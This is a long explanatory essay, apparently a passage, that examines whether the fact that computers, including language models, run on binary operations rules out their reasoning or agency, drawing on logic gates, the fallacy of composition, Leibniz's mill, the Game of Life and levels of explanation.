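# Can a computer have reason or agency if everything it does is binary operations?

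## The argument from binary operations, and the machine it describes

A digital computer stores all its data as zeros and ones, and everything it does to them is a combination of a few simple operations. Some people conclude that no computer can reason or act on goals of its own, however clever its output looks. If they are right, their conclusion applies to every artificial intelligence (AI) system that runs on a digital computer, including the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which hold conversations, write software and solve mathematical problems.

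Reason here means, roughly, the ability to draw conclusions from grounds, and agency means the ability to act for a goal. Consciousness is a separate question, because a person could hold that a computer reasons but feels nothing.

The argument from binary operations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Everything a computer does consists of binary operations.
2. No binary operation is a piece of reasoning or an act for a goal.
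3. So nothing a computer does is reasoning or goal-directed.

People seldom write the argument out like this. They usually make it as a remark ("it's only ones and zeros", "it's just code") or through a thought experiment such as the paper test, in which someone copies each state of the machine onto a sheet of paper and asks whether the stack of paper thinks. Premise (1) is true for present purposes, although a chip also contains clocks, memory cells and power lines. Premise (2) is hard to deny of anything so small. But (3) does not follow from (1) and (2), and one of the smallest circuits in a computer is enough to show this.

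### One plus one

A bit has two possible values, written as 0 and 1. On a chip, a low voltage on a wire usually counts as 0 and a high voltage as 1. (Philosophers dispute whether the zeros and ones are in the wire or only in our description of it.) A logic gate is a circuit of a few transistors that takes in one or two bits and puts out one. Two input bits can take four combinations, and the output for each is either 0 or 1, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible two-input gates. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) lists them all in a single table.

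Two of the sixteen matter here. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An XOR gate, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of them is. Send the same two bits, A and B, into one gate of each kind and you have a half adder:

| A | B | AND | XOR | A + B in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

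The columns of a binary number count ones, twos, fours and so on, instead of ones, tens and hundreds, so "10" in binary is two. When the circuit adds 1 and 1, each gate receives both 1s. The XOR gate outputs 0 because its inputs are the same, and this 0 goes in the ones column. The AND gate outputs 1, the carry, which goes in the twos column. Together the outputs form 10, the binary sum of 1 and 1.

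Unlike a half adder, a full adder has an input for a carry from the column to its right. It takes three bits (*a*, *b* and the incoming carry *c*) and outputs a sum digit, *a* XOR *b* XOR *c*, and a new carry, which is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. A row of full adders can add numbers of any length. For example, 3 + 1 in binary is 11 + 01. The right-hand column is 1 + 1, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The next column is 1 + 0 plus the carry, which again gives 0 and a carry of 1. The answer is 100, or four.

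We can test the argument by replacing reasoning with addition. A half adder does only one AND operation and one XOR operation. Neither operation alone adds two digits, because XOR gives 0 for 1 + 1 and AND gives 0 for 1 + 0. The argument would then conclude that nothing the half adder does is addition. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so an argument of this form does not prove its conclusion by its form alone.

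The objection that the half adder does not really add, and that people merely read its output as a sum, is a claim about where symbols get their meaning. It may be true, but it is not part of (1) or (2). The half adder does not show that computers reason either, because gates working together may be able to add but not reason. Anyone who wants to reach (3) has to explain what makes reasoning different from addition.

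### The premises that people add

Four candidates come up again and again, often without anyone stating them:

- The Composition premise: a whole lacks reason and agency if all its parts lack them.
- The Redundancy premise: a complete low-level account leaves nothing for talk of goals and reasons to explain or cause.
- The Syntax premise: operations defined by the form of symbols alone can never give those symbols meaning for the system.
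- The Origin premise: a system's goals are not its own if its makers or users put them there.

Given the Composition premise, (3) follows immediately. The Redundancy premise offers another way to reach (3). On this premise, if the gates account for every output, saying that the machine "concluded" or "wanted" something adds no facts.

The Syntax premise supports a conclusion about reason only with a second premise, that nobody can reason with symbols that mean nothing to them. A similar idea is well known in current debates about AI through the phrase "stochastic parrots". Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of the scale, data and harms of these systems. The claim that they stitch together linguistic form without reference to meaning was only one part of that critique.

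The Origin premise is relevant to agency but has little bearing on reason, because a system could reason very well while serving somebody else's goals. Its most famous precursor is Ada Lovelace's 1843 objection that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do.

The four are largely independent, so a person can give up one and keep the other three. In conversation people switch between them without noticing, which is partly why the dispute seems never to end.

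### From gates to a language model

Whichever premise a person prefers, (1) still has to be true of the AI systems in question. It is true of them, and there are not many steps from the half adder to a chatbot.

A processor contains circuits for a fixed set of small jobs, such as adding two numbers, copying a number into memory, or jumping to another point in the program if the last result was zero. A machine instruction is a pattern of bits that triggers one of these jobs, and the program a processor runs is a long list of these instructions. Few programmers write them by hand. Most write in languages such as C or Python, which use words and formulas. A program called a compiler translates C into machine instructions, while Python code is usually carried out step by step by another program, called an interpreter. So the code a programmer reads already describes the computation at a higher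 level than the logic gates.

Most AI systems in the news are neural networks. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes, with a number, called a weight, on each connection. Each node multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It measures the network's error on an example, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

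A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given "To be or not to", the model might assign its highest probability to "be". A small routine then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. This first round of training, called pretraining, produces a model that continues text well but follows instructions badly. Further training on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers turns it into something like ChatGPT. These later rounds change the same weights rather than adding a separate filter.

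The industry uses the word "agent" for a language model running in a loop. As Lin describes it, the surrounding software treats some of the model's output as commands, such as searching a database or running a program, carries them out, and adds the results to the text the model receives next. For example, the model might output a command to test some software. If the test fails, the error message goes into the next input, and the model might then output a repair. Lin observes that such a loop can work as a decision-making controller even though every call to the model is still next-token prediction. The industry's use of the word doesn't settle whether the system is an agent in the sense that a person is, which is the question in dispute.

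Multiplication in a neural network also reduces to logic gates. Networks mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, a fraction and an exponent. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (Luo and Sun, 2024) describes how a circuit multiplies two of these numbers by XORing the signs, adding the exponents, multiplying the fractions and rounding the result. Adders and AND gates can carry out each of these steps.

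In *NEXUS*, Tang (2026) starts from artificial neurons that output 1 when their input exceeds a threshold. Such a neuron with two inputs is an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5 and an OR gate (1 if at least one input is 1) if the threshold is 0.5. From these and a NOT gate, Tang builds adders, then floating-point arithmetic, then the exponentials and other functions in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Tang reports that the result matched the accuracy of ordinary networks in tests on models up to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its term "bit-exact" is a little generous, because the outputs differed from the standard ones by about six units in the last binary place on average. But premise (1) does not depend on this experiment, because ordinary chips already do the same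 arithmetic with ordinary gates.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for an inference closely related to the step from (1) and (2) to (3). The fallacy is to infer that, because pretraining optimises a language model to predict tokens, the model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. They find two mistakes in this inference. First, it ignores later training, which optimises the model for other things. This objection doesn't work against the argument from binary operations, because the machine still runs on binary operations after later training. Second, it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

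Here the binary argument is stronger than the related argument, because a gate-by-gate account does not involve training objectives and is complete at its own level of description. A level of description is the vocabulary (voltages, bits, algorithms, goals) in which someone describes a system and predicts its behaviour. Both arguments use the words "all it does". Inferring "no other description is true" from "this description is complete" requires the Redundancy premise or something much like it.

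### What one token costs

We can estimate the order of magnitude of the number of binary operations needed to produce a single token, but not the exact number. This estimate is for a model with 70 billion weights and assumes that every weight takes part in producing every token, although in some recent designs only a fraction of them do. It also assumes that the program has kept its results for the earlier text, so it has to run the network only for the newest token. The estimate leaves out the work of relating that token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, and the work of moving data in and out of memory.

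For each weight, the machine then does two arithmetic operations. It multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. Seventy billion weights therefore need about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token. *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2* (Carlini, 2023) gives a complete program for running an early language model, and at its centre is a loop around a single line that does one multiplication and one addition.

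Each of those takes many gates. Luo and Sun estimate that one 16-bit floating-point multiplication takes about 584. *Accurate Neural Training with 4-bit Matrix Multiplications at Standard Formats* (2021) estimates that adding to the running total takes 731 gates if the total has 16 bits and 2,453 if it has 32. Nvidia's Hopper chips support both sizes, according to *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023). *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026), a study of circuits that classify heartbeats, gives a far lower figure of 100 gate operations for any arithmetic operation. It warns that the true number is probably much higher, so 100 can serve as a lower bound.

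| Assumption | Gates per weight | Gate operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gates per arithmetic operation | 200 | 14 trillion |
| 16-bit multiplication, 16-bit total | 1,315 | about 92 trillion |
| 16-bit multiplication, 32-bit total | 3,037 | about 213 trillion |

These figures are approximate. Luo and Sun count a half adder as five gates because they break the XOR gate into four simpler ones, while *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) counts three. Their figure of 584 also looks low, because it allows 18 full adders for multiplying two 11-bit fractions, and the schoolbook layout needs about a hundred. The number of physical switchings also differs from the number of gate operations, because a gate does not always change state when it produces an output. A fair estimate is around a hundred trillion gate operations per token. A person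 doing one operation a second without stopping would need about three million years to produce one token.

The number does not answer the argument, though people sometimes offer it as a reply. If a single AND gate does not reason, a defender of (3) can say that a hundred trillion of them do not reason either. This relies again on the Composition premise, which the count alone neither supports nor refutes. The count does show how far removed the gates are from anything a user of the system sees.

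### Written code and learned weights

For a lot of older software, a programmer more or less wrote down, line by line, what the machine should do in each situation. People who say "it's just code" often have this in mind, but a language model isn't written that way.

*Intro to Large Language Models* (2024), a written summary of a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, explains that the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model consists of two files. One holds the weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The match with the 140 billion operations above is a coincidence, since that figure comes from two operations per weight. The other file is the program that runs the weights, and it needs only about 500 lines of C. Carlini got the program for GPT-2, a model from 2019, down to about 3,000 bytes, and remarks that essentially nothing is missing from it "except for the actual model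 weights". Such a program contains nothing about grammar, France or chess. It multiplies tables of numbers, and it would carry out the same operations if the numbers were random.

Karpathy's *microgpt* shows where the useful numbers come from. The program is a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a tiny language model. Julio's *Demystifying AI* dates its release to February 12, 2026. The model has 4,192 weights, which start out random, and it trains on about 32,000 first names, predicting them one letter at a time. At the start, its average error score (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next letter) is about 3.3, the same as for blind guessing among 27 symbols. After a thousand rounds of small adjustments, the score is about 2.37, and the model produces names such as "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". The file contains no rule about which letters go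 together in a name. Karpathy writes that the same program will learn to generate city names or short poems if it is given those as data, with the rest of the code unchanged.

So the behaviour of a language model depends mostly on numbers that no person chose one by one. It also depends on the instructions in the input, the method of picking tokens and the attached tools. The software that serves a commercial model to millions of users is far longer than 500 lines, but Karpathy attributes the extra code to efficiency and scale, and says it leaves the core algorithm unchanged.

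The argument from binary operations still applies to a machine whose behaviour nobody wrote, because its weights and training are binary too. Seventy billion weights of 16 bits each are 1.12 trillion zeros and ones, and the processor handles them like any others. Every small adjustment to a weight during training is arithmetic carried out by gates. Karpathy says of his program that "no magic is happening", and leaves readers to decide whether the result deserves the word "understanding".

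Petersen and colleagues built networks that learn which binary operations to perform. Each node is one of the sixteen two-input logic gates, chosen during training, and the finished network has no weights. Gates cannot change by small steps, so during training each node is a weighted mixture of all sixteen, with each gate replaced by a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1, such as A × B for AND or A + B − 2AB for XOR. Training adjusts the weights in the mixture, and at the end each node keeps only its most likely gate. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, such a circuit classified more than 97.5 per cent of images correctly, at over a million images a second on one processor core. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) reports that a larger network of the same family, with 61 million gates, reached 86.29 per cent on a harder image test.

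Nobody chose the gates in those circuits one by one, but every node in them is a gate like the two in the half adder. A circuit can therefore be both learned and binary, and a defender of the argument can accept the facts about training without changing premise (1). Learning does raise some doubt about the Origin premise, since it becomes harder to say who put a given goal into the machine. That doubt is limited, because people still chose the training text and the objective, and people ranked the answers.

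## Whether a whole can have what its parts lack

The circuits that Petersen and colleagues trained can tell a handwritten 3 from a handwritten 8, although no single gate in them can. This counts against the Composition premise. A defender of the premise can answer that recognising digits isn't reasoning, and that a whole may be able to reason only if its parts can. So we need to know which properties a whole can have when its parts lack them, and whether these include reason and agency.

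### When the parts settle the matter

Sometimes the inference from parts to whole is good. If no part of a bicycle contains gold, the bicycle contains no gold. The bicycle's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts, however they fit together. When this kind of inference fails, logicians call it the fallacy of composition. *Composition and Division*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, quotes Aristotle rejecting the argument that one good thing cannot be made up of two bad things.

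Gough and Daniel (2009), in *The Fallacy of Composition*, say such arguments assume, without stating it, that what is true of the parts is also true of the whole. Following the philosopher William Rowe, they hold that logical form can't separate the good arguments from the bad, so one has to look at the property involved. "All the parts of the chair are brown, so the chair is brown" is a good argument, but "all the ingredients are tasty, so the goulash is tasty" has the same form and is not.

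In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue that we can safely infer that a whole has a property of its parts only if the property involves no comparison with a standard and doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged. "Light" fails the first condition, because a light machine part and a light machine have to meet different standards. Shape fails the second, since four triangles can form a bigger triangle or a rectangle. So does being poisonous, since sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but combine to make table salt.

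A rough test of whether a property depends on arrangement is to rearrange the parts and see whether the property survives. A dismantled bicycle has the same mass as before. Ice and liquid water consist of the same molecules, but no single molecule is solid or liquid. If the lines of a long proof are shuffled, they no longer prove the theorem, although no single line proved it before. A ground-up bacterium may still have all its molecules, but it is no longer alive.

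Like the proof and the bacterium, reason and agency seem to depend on how the parts are connected. To draw a conclusion from grounds, a system has to reach the conclusion because of the grounds, not merely store both. To act for a goal, it has to connect what it detects with what it does, so that its behavior changes with the circumstances. These are relations between states. A chess computer rewired at random would stop playing chess, and a brain with its cells connected at random would not be able to do mathematics.

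So the Composition premise is not a safe general rule, and applying it to reason and agency requires further argument. That doesn't show that computers reason. Being edible also depends on how parts are arranged, yet no arrangement of bricks is edible. Perhaps no arrangement of logic gates can reason, but that claim needs an argument about machines in particular. Two well-known arguments for it start from what we would see inside a machine.

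### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, begun in 1714, the German philosopher Leibniz imagines a machine whose structure makes it think, feel and perceive. If we enlarged it in proportion until we could walk inside, as into a mill, he argues that we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine. Earlier in the work he writes that "what is in the composite can come only from its simple ingredients", which is close to the Composition premise.

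Leibniz uses the word "perception" more broadly than we do. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, says it is nearer to what we would call thought. Leibniz distinguishes perception from reason, which he defines as the knowledge of necessary truths. His mill argument applies to reason only because he thinks that minds that reason also perceive.

Scholars disagree about how the argument is meant to work. Lodge (2014) surveys three readings and adds a fourth. Duncan finds two arguments in Leibniz's writings. One starts from Leibniz's definition of perception as the expression of many things in something simple. On this definition, a mill cannot perceive because it has parts, and neither can a brain. The conclusion follows from the definition, but Duncan points out that no materialist would accept the definition. The other argument, which Duncan finds in section 17, starts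 from what the visitor sees. Nothing in the mill explains perception, so nothing in the mill could produce it. Readers don't have to agree with Leibniz in advance to accept this argument, but they do have to accept that if we cannot explain how a mill could perceive, then it cannot perceive.

Duncan shows how risky the step is with another of Leibniz's arguments. Leibniz argued that matter has no natural power to attract other matter across empty space, because nobody could conceive of a mechanical explanation for it. Newton was right about this and Leibniz was wrong. Duncan adds that the argument could fail for gravity without failing for the mind. The gravity case still shows how hard it is to judge that something can never be explained.

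Leibniz's visitor also looks at the parts one at a time, which is a bad way to find anything that depends on how they work together. Leibniz designed a calculating machine with toothed wheels. If it were enlarged like the mill, a visitor would again see only parts pushing one another, and might well conclude that the machine did no addition. A visitor with the plans, who knew which wheel stood for the tens and how the carry worked, could explain every sum. The mill example does show that perception is not one more part alongside the wheels. It may also still have some force against mechanical accounts of conscious feeling, since many people think that even perfect plans would leave feeling unexplained. It gives much less reason to think that no plan could explain how a machine gets from grounds to a conclusion.

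### The paper test

The paper test replaces the walk with a stack of sheets. At each tick of a computer's clock, someone writes all the machine's zeros and ones in order on a new sheet and lays it on top of the last. Flipping through the stack like a flipbook then shows the same sequence of states that the machine had. Defenders of the test think the flipping paper obviously has no intelligence or will, in the ink or anywhere else. They argue that a computer is the same thing with electricity changing the states, so no computer will ever think.

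For the 70-billion-weight model, the weights alone would fill about 370 million ordinary pages at every tick, at 3,000 digits a page. Defenders reasonably reply that the supply of paper is unlimited in a thought experiment.

The stack is only a record. In a running computer each state brings about the next, so changing a bit in memory may change later states. If you change a digit on the fifth sheet, the sixth stays the same, because you copied it from the machine. The test assumes that two things with the same sequence of states are alike in every way that matters to thinking. The same reasoning would imply that nobody has ever played chess, because a written record of the position after each move contains everything that counts in a game, and the record isn't playing.

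A defender could change the test so that someone follows the machine's rules to work out each sheet from the previous one. But then the person, pencil and paper together make up a very slow computer, and it is no longer obvious that this computer couldn't reason. Anyone who simply says it couldn't is assuming the conclusion. There are serious arguments for that conclusion, but they are about symbols and meaning rather than parts and wholes.

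The test does establish that a list of a computer's states is not a thinker. The question about the ink relies on the Composition premise, because it assumes that intelligence would have to be in one of the ingredients. But nobody could say whether a half adder's addition is in its XOR gate or its AND gate.

### Reduction, elimination and supervenience

Both arguments may appeal to people partly because of a different thought, that once engineers have accounted for every voltage, there seems to be nothing else in the machine.

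The claim that a computer's activity is "only ones and zeros" can be meant as a reduction or an elimination. Reduction is showing that one kind of thing is nothing over and above another. The temperature of a gas is the average energy of motion of its molecules, but the gas still has a temperature. Elimination is concluding that the thing never existed. Chemists once believed that burning objects gave off a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists concluded that there was no such substance. The claim about ones and zeros sounds like a reduction, but it rules out reasoning only if it is an elimination.

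Some philosophers favour elimination. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, discusses the eliminative materialism of Paul Churchland, who denies that beliefs exist. If Churchland is right, neither computers nor people have beliefs, which is a broader conclusion than most users of the binary argument want.

Supervenience is a weaker relation than reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) gives the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, uses the example of two tables, which cannot differ in solidity without differing in their atoms. Two equally solid tables can still differ in their atoms. If reasoning supervened on the workings of a computer, two machines with the same circuits, bits and inputs would either both reason or both fail to. Two machines with different circuits might still reason alike, which is a case of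 multiple realisation.

Sometimes the lower level has to include more than the object itself. Bennett points out that the shapes on a dollar bill depend only on its ink, but whether it is a dollar also depends on who printed it and where. A counterfeit bill is still counterfeit even if it is physically identical to a real one. So even if reasoning supervenes on physical facts, those facts may include a computer's history and surroundings.

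Supervenience also explains very little. Bennett notes that "2 + 2 = 4" supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because arithmetic never varies and so cannot vary without a change of shirt. A dualist, who holds that the mind is not physical, could also accept a kind of supervenience if strict laws tied each mental state to a brain state. Saying that reason supervenes on gates or neurons does not explain how they could produce it. A case in which we can see every step from the parts to the whole would help.

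### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway invented such a case, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, described it for a wide audience. The Game of Life takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each of them on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick all the cells change together according to these rules:

- If exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
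- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- Otherwise the cell is off at the next tick.

That is all the physics there is. A glider is a pattern of five cells, shown here with O for on and a dot for off:

```
Start     Tick 1    Tick 2    Tick 3    Tick 4
.O..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..O.      O.O.      ..O.      .O..      ..O.
OOO.      .OO.      O.O.      ..OO      ...O
....      .O..      .OO.      .OO.      .OOO
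```

At each tick, two cells go off and two others, each with exactly three neighbours on, come on. At tick 1, the cell at the top and the cell at the left end of the row of three go off because each has only one neighbour on. The cells that come on are at the left end of the second row and below the middle of the row of three. At tick 2, the left-hand cell in the second row goes off with one neighbour on, and the second cell of the third row goes off with four. The two cells that go off at tick 3 each have one neighbour on, while at tick 4 one has one and the other has four. After four ticks, the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further to the right.

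It is natural to say that the glider has moved, even though squares can't move and only one of the original five is on at the end. Runestone Academy's *Realism* asks whether gliders are therefore unreal, and points out that a hurricane is also just a pattern of air flow and that people aren't made of the same cells over time either.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it. For example, a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form black and white bars with a few stray dots, you could use fewer bits by sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for the following dots". Gliders easily meet this test. Someone who knows about them can predict that a glider will be 1,000 cells lower and 1,000 cells further right after 4,000 ticks, if nothing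 gets in its way, without working out the state of any cell in between.

Gliders can also be used to compute. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, describes "guns", which fire off gliders at regular intervals, and "eaters", which destroy the gliders that hit them. Groups of these can work as AND, OR and NOT gates, and Conway proved that such gates can be connected into a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. Dennett imagines one of these machines playing chess against itself. He cites an estimate that a related construction would need about ten trillion cells, or a screen some three kilometres wide at one millimetre per cell. A visitor walking across that screen, as through Leibniz's mill, would probably see only squares going on and off. Someone who knew that the pattern was playing chess could predict its next move by working out the best one, instead of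 calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

The paper test has made many people suspicious of the word "emergence", which the test's defenders regard as the name of an occult power. Bedau has some sympathy for this complaint. He distinguishes strong emergence from weak emergence. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts, an idea he finds "uncomfortably like magic". In weak emergence, the whole has no such extra power. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the small-scale rules and the starting conditions (plus any outside influences), but only by simulating the system step by step.

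A lone glider isn't weakly emergent in this sense, because we can predict its path without a simulation. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, is a better example. It throws off gliders and debris, and nobody can tell by looking at it whether it will grow for ever. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 ticks, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau admits he has no proof that simulation is the only way to find this out. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks Bedau's definition is too broad, and also requires the large-scale states to have a compressed description. This brings the notion closer to Dennett's real patterns.

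A glider still doesn't reason, because it has no grounds and draws no conclusions. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* describes a glider's "possible knowledge" of its surroundings, but it uses a theory of biology that applies "cognition" to far more than reasoning. The chess-playing pattern is a harder case. Its moves can be predicted from goals, and whether that makes it an agent depends on what agency requires. In the Game of Life, simple rules for cells fix everything that happens, yet there are moving objects, logic gates and computers that no cell resembles. Leibniz could reply that these are all shapes and motions, and that thought is not. That reply is an argument about thought in particular, and he would need it whether or not the Composition premise were true.

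### No neuron reasons either

The best-known objection to the Composition premise is that it applies to people. An ion channel, a protein that lets charged atoms through a cell's membrane, doesn't reason. Neither does a neuron, which receives chemical signals and sometimes sends a pulse. If people are made entirely of such parts, and a whole lacks reason whenever all its parts lack it, then people lack reason. But people do reason, so either the premise is false or people are not made entirely of such parts.

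Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) describes an argument between an AI enthusiast and a detractor. The detractor says that a computer is only electric charges moving around. The enthusiast replies that the detractor is only particles moving around, too, which the detractor denies. This comparison can't show that computers reason, because a brain and a chip may differ in exactly the way that matters. But the detractor does have to say what that difference is, and the usual answers differ widely.

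Dualists think a person reasons with a part that is not physical. They can therefore accept the Composition premise, since people do have a part that reasons. But to conclude that computers cannot reason, they must also claim that no computer has, or could have, a non-physical mind attached to it. Leibniz is consistent, because he denies thought to brains as well as to mills. But he also thinks the ultimate ingredients of things have perceptions of a sort. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* says that he grants even inanimate objects something like a mind, so he could not say that a machine's ultimate ingredients are all mindless. Duncan quotes John Locke, who thought we could not rule out that God had given "some systems of matter fitly disposed" the power to think. If that is possible for brains, a believer needs a further reason to exclude computers.

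Thomists, who follow the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, hold that a human being is a single substance and that the whole person thinks, so no neuron has to reason. They also hold that understanding is not the work of any bodily organ, so for them human reason is not wholly material. They see a computer, by contrast, as a collection of parts that people have put together for a purpose, without the unity of a living thing. A Thomist can therefore give up the Composition premise completely and rely instead on a theory of which wholes are true substances and which of those have an intellect. That theory may be right, but the fact that computers run on binary operations doesn't support it.

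The detractor in Catholic Insight's essay relies on a related idea, that a perfect imitation of something is still an imitation. A forged signature of the baseball player Pete Rose is not his signature, even if no test can tell them apart. This is true of signatures and dollar bills because who made them is part of what they are, but a perfect copy of a proof is a proof. So the essay's argument depends on reasoning being more like a signature than like a proof. The essay grants that its argument ultimately rests on an appreciation of what a person is, which has to be shown and can't be conveyed as a set of statements, so a reader who doesn't already have that appreciation is left with few claims to dispute.

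Other critics accept that brains do the thinking but say that they differ physically from computers. A computer has separate states and a clock, and a brain has neither. Neurons are not simply on or off, and a lot of continuous activity goes on inside them, some of it poorly understood. On this view nobody could write down a brain's state at an instant, even with unlimited paper, so the paper test doesn't apply to people. The philosopher John Searle makes a similar claim, that brains have causal powers which programs lack.

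If all of this is true of brains, the paper test doesn't apply to people, but the Composition premise still does, because a continuously changing neuron doesn't reason any more than a switch does. Voltages in a chip also vary continuously, and engineers ignore the variation because only on and off matter to the computation. The critics therefore have to claim that the finer detail in a brain does matter to reasoning. Experiments can partly settle this, but the critics also need to explain what the detail contributes, since rivers and flames change continuously and don't reason.

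## What a low-level description explains and what it leaves out

Someone can give up the Composition premise and still think that if the gates account for every output, saying that a computer reasons adds nothing. This Redundancy premise is partly a claim about explanation and partly a claim about causes. The two need separate treatment because a description could help to explain a machine's behaviour without identifying any extra cause. The claim about explanation is easier to test. Engineers know the low-level workings of some machines completely, and if the premise is right, someone with all those facts should have no questions left about what the machine does.

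### One program at four levels

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that anyone who wants to understand an information-processing machine has to answer questions at three levels:

- Computational level: what does the machine compute, and why is that the right thing to compute for the task?
- Algorithmic level: how does it represent its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other?
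- Implementation level: what physical parts carry out those steps?

A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can be described at three levels. At the computational level, it takes a position and returns a move that secures the best result still possible against a perfect opponent. This is the right thing to compute because the game involves no chance or hidden information, so the result from any position is fixed if neither side makes a mistake. At the algorithmic level, the program might store each square as two bits, try every possible continuation and pick the move whose worst outcome is best. At the implementation level, the bits are voltages in memory cells and the comparisons are transistors switching on and off.

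A second program could make the same moves by looking them up in a table, since only a few thousand positions can come up in a game. The two programs have the same description at the computational level but very different ones at the algorithmic level.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed another level of description in *The Knowledge Level* (1982), above the symbols and steps of a program. At this level we describe a system only by its goals, its knowledge and the actions open to it. We predict its behaviour by assuming that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Newell called this the principle of rationality. Suppose the program plays crosses, cannot win on this move, and faces a single threat, two noughts in the top row with the third square empty. We can predict that it will take the third square without knowing whether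 it searches or uses a table, or what chip it runs on.

The knowledge level leaves things out too, as Newell accepted. If the program has two winning moves, the principle doesn't predict which it will make. That may depend on the order in which the algorithm checks the squares. If the program loses because a memory cell has failed, we have to look at the hardware to explain the loss. Newell also used "knows" and "goal" in a thin sense, so a system that fits his description may or may not be an agent, depending on what agency requires.

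A defender of the Redundancy premise can attribute all this to convenience. On this view, people talk about threats and wins because they are too slow to follow the transistors, and a being that could follow them wouldn't need to.

### The peg and the dominoes

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's well-known answer in "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975) uses a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch across. A square peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole. It doesn't go through the round one because the peg and the board are rigid and the diagonal of the peg's face, 15/16 × √2 or about 1.33 inches, is too long.

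Someone could instead list the position and speed of every atom in the peg and the board, calculate every path the peg could take, and find that none of them goes through the round hole. Putnam thought this was either no explanation or a terrible one.

A patient enough being could work out the geometry from the list of facts about the atoms, but it would then have the geometrical explanation as well as the list. That explanation still applies if you swap the wooden peg for a steel one, which would need a new list. You can also use it to work out that the peg would fit if you cut its sides to about 0.7 inches. Nearly all of the enormous number of facts in the list could have been different without changing the result.

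The peg is a simple case of multiple realisation. A rigid square peg can be made of wood, steel or hard plastic, and the explanation uses only what those pegs have in common. Putnam wanted to say the same about minds, that what they are made of matters little to psychology. The example shows that a complete low-level account can miss a good explanation, but it doesn't establish Putnam's claim about minds, because thinking might depend on its material in a way that squareness does not.

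In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Douglas Hofstadter imagines a network of dominoes that works like a computer. The dominoes spring back up after they fall, so the chains can carry signals repeatedly. The network tests whether 641 is prime by trying possible divisors, and one stretch of dominoes falls only if it finds one. A bystander points to a domino in that stretch and asks why it never falls. One could answer that the domino before it never falls, which is correct but raises the same question about that domino. One could also answer that 641 is prime, so the network never finds a divisor.

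If 641 had a divisor other than 1 and itself, it would have a prime divisor no larger than its square root, about 25.3. None of the nine primes from 2 to 23 divides it, so 641 is prime. If the input were 643, which is also prime, many dominoes would fall at different moments, but the one the bystander asked about would stay up. If it were 639, which is 3 × 213, that domino would fall. A record of every domino during the run for 641 doesn't show what would happen with 643 or 639. Simulating the chain separately for each number would show both results, but anyone summarising them would end up saying that the domino falls when the number isn't prime.

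The primality of 641 explains why the domino stays up, even though the number does not physically hold it up. If a chip ran the same computation, primality would also explain why a certain wire never carried a high voltage. In Millière and Buckner's terms, an algorithm is independent of its medium, so different mechanisms can implement it.

However, both examples have the weakness that we already knew about the geometry and the prime numbers. A harder test would be to give someone all the low-level facts about a machine but no hint of what its parts were for.

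### A microprocessor treated as a brain

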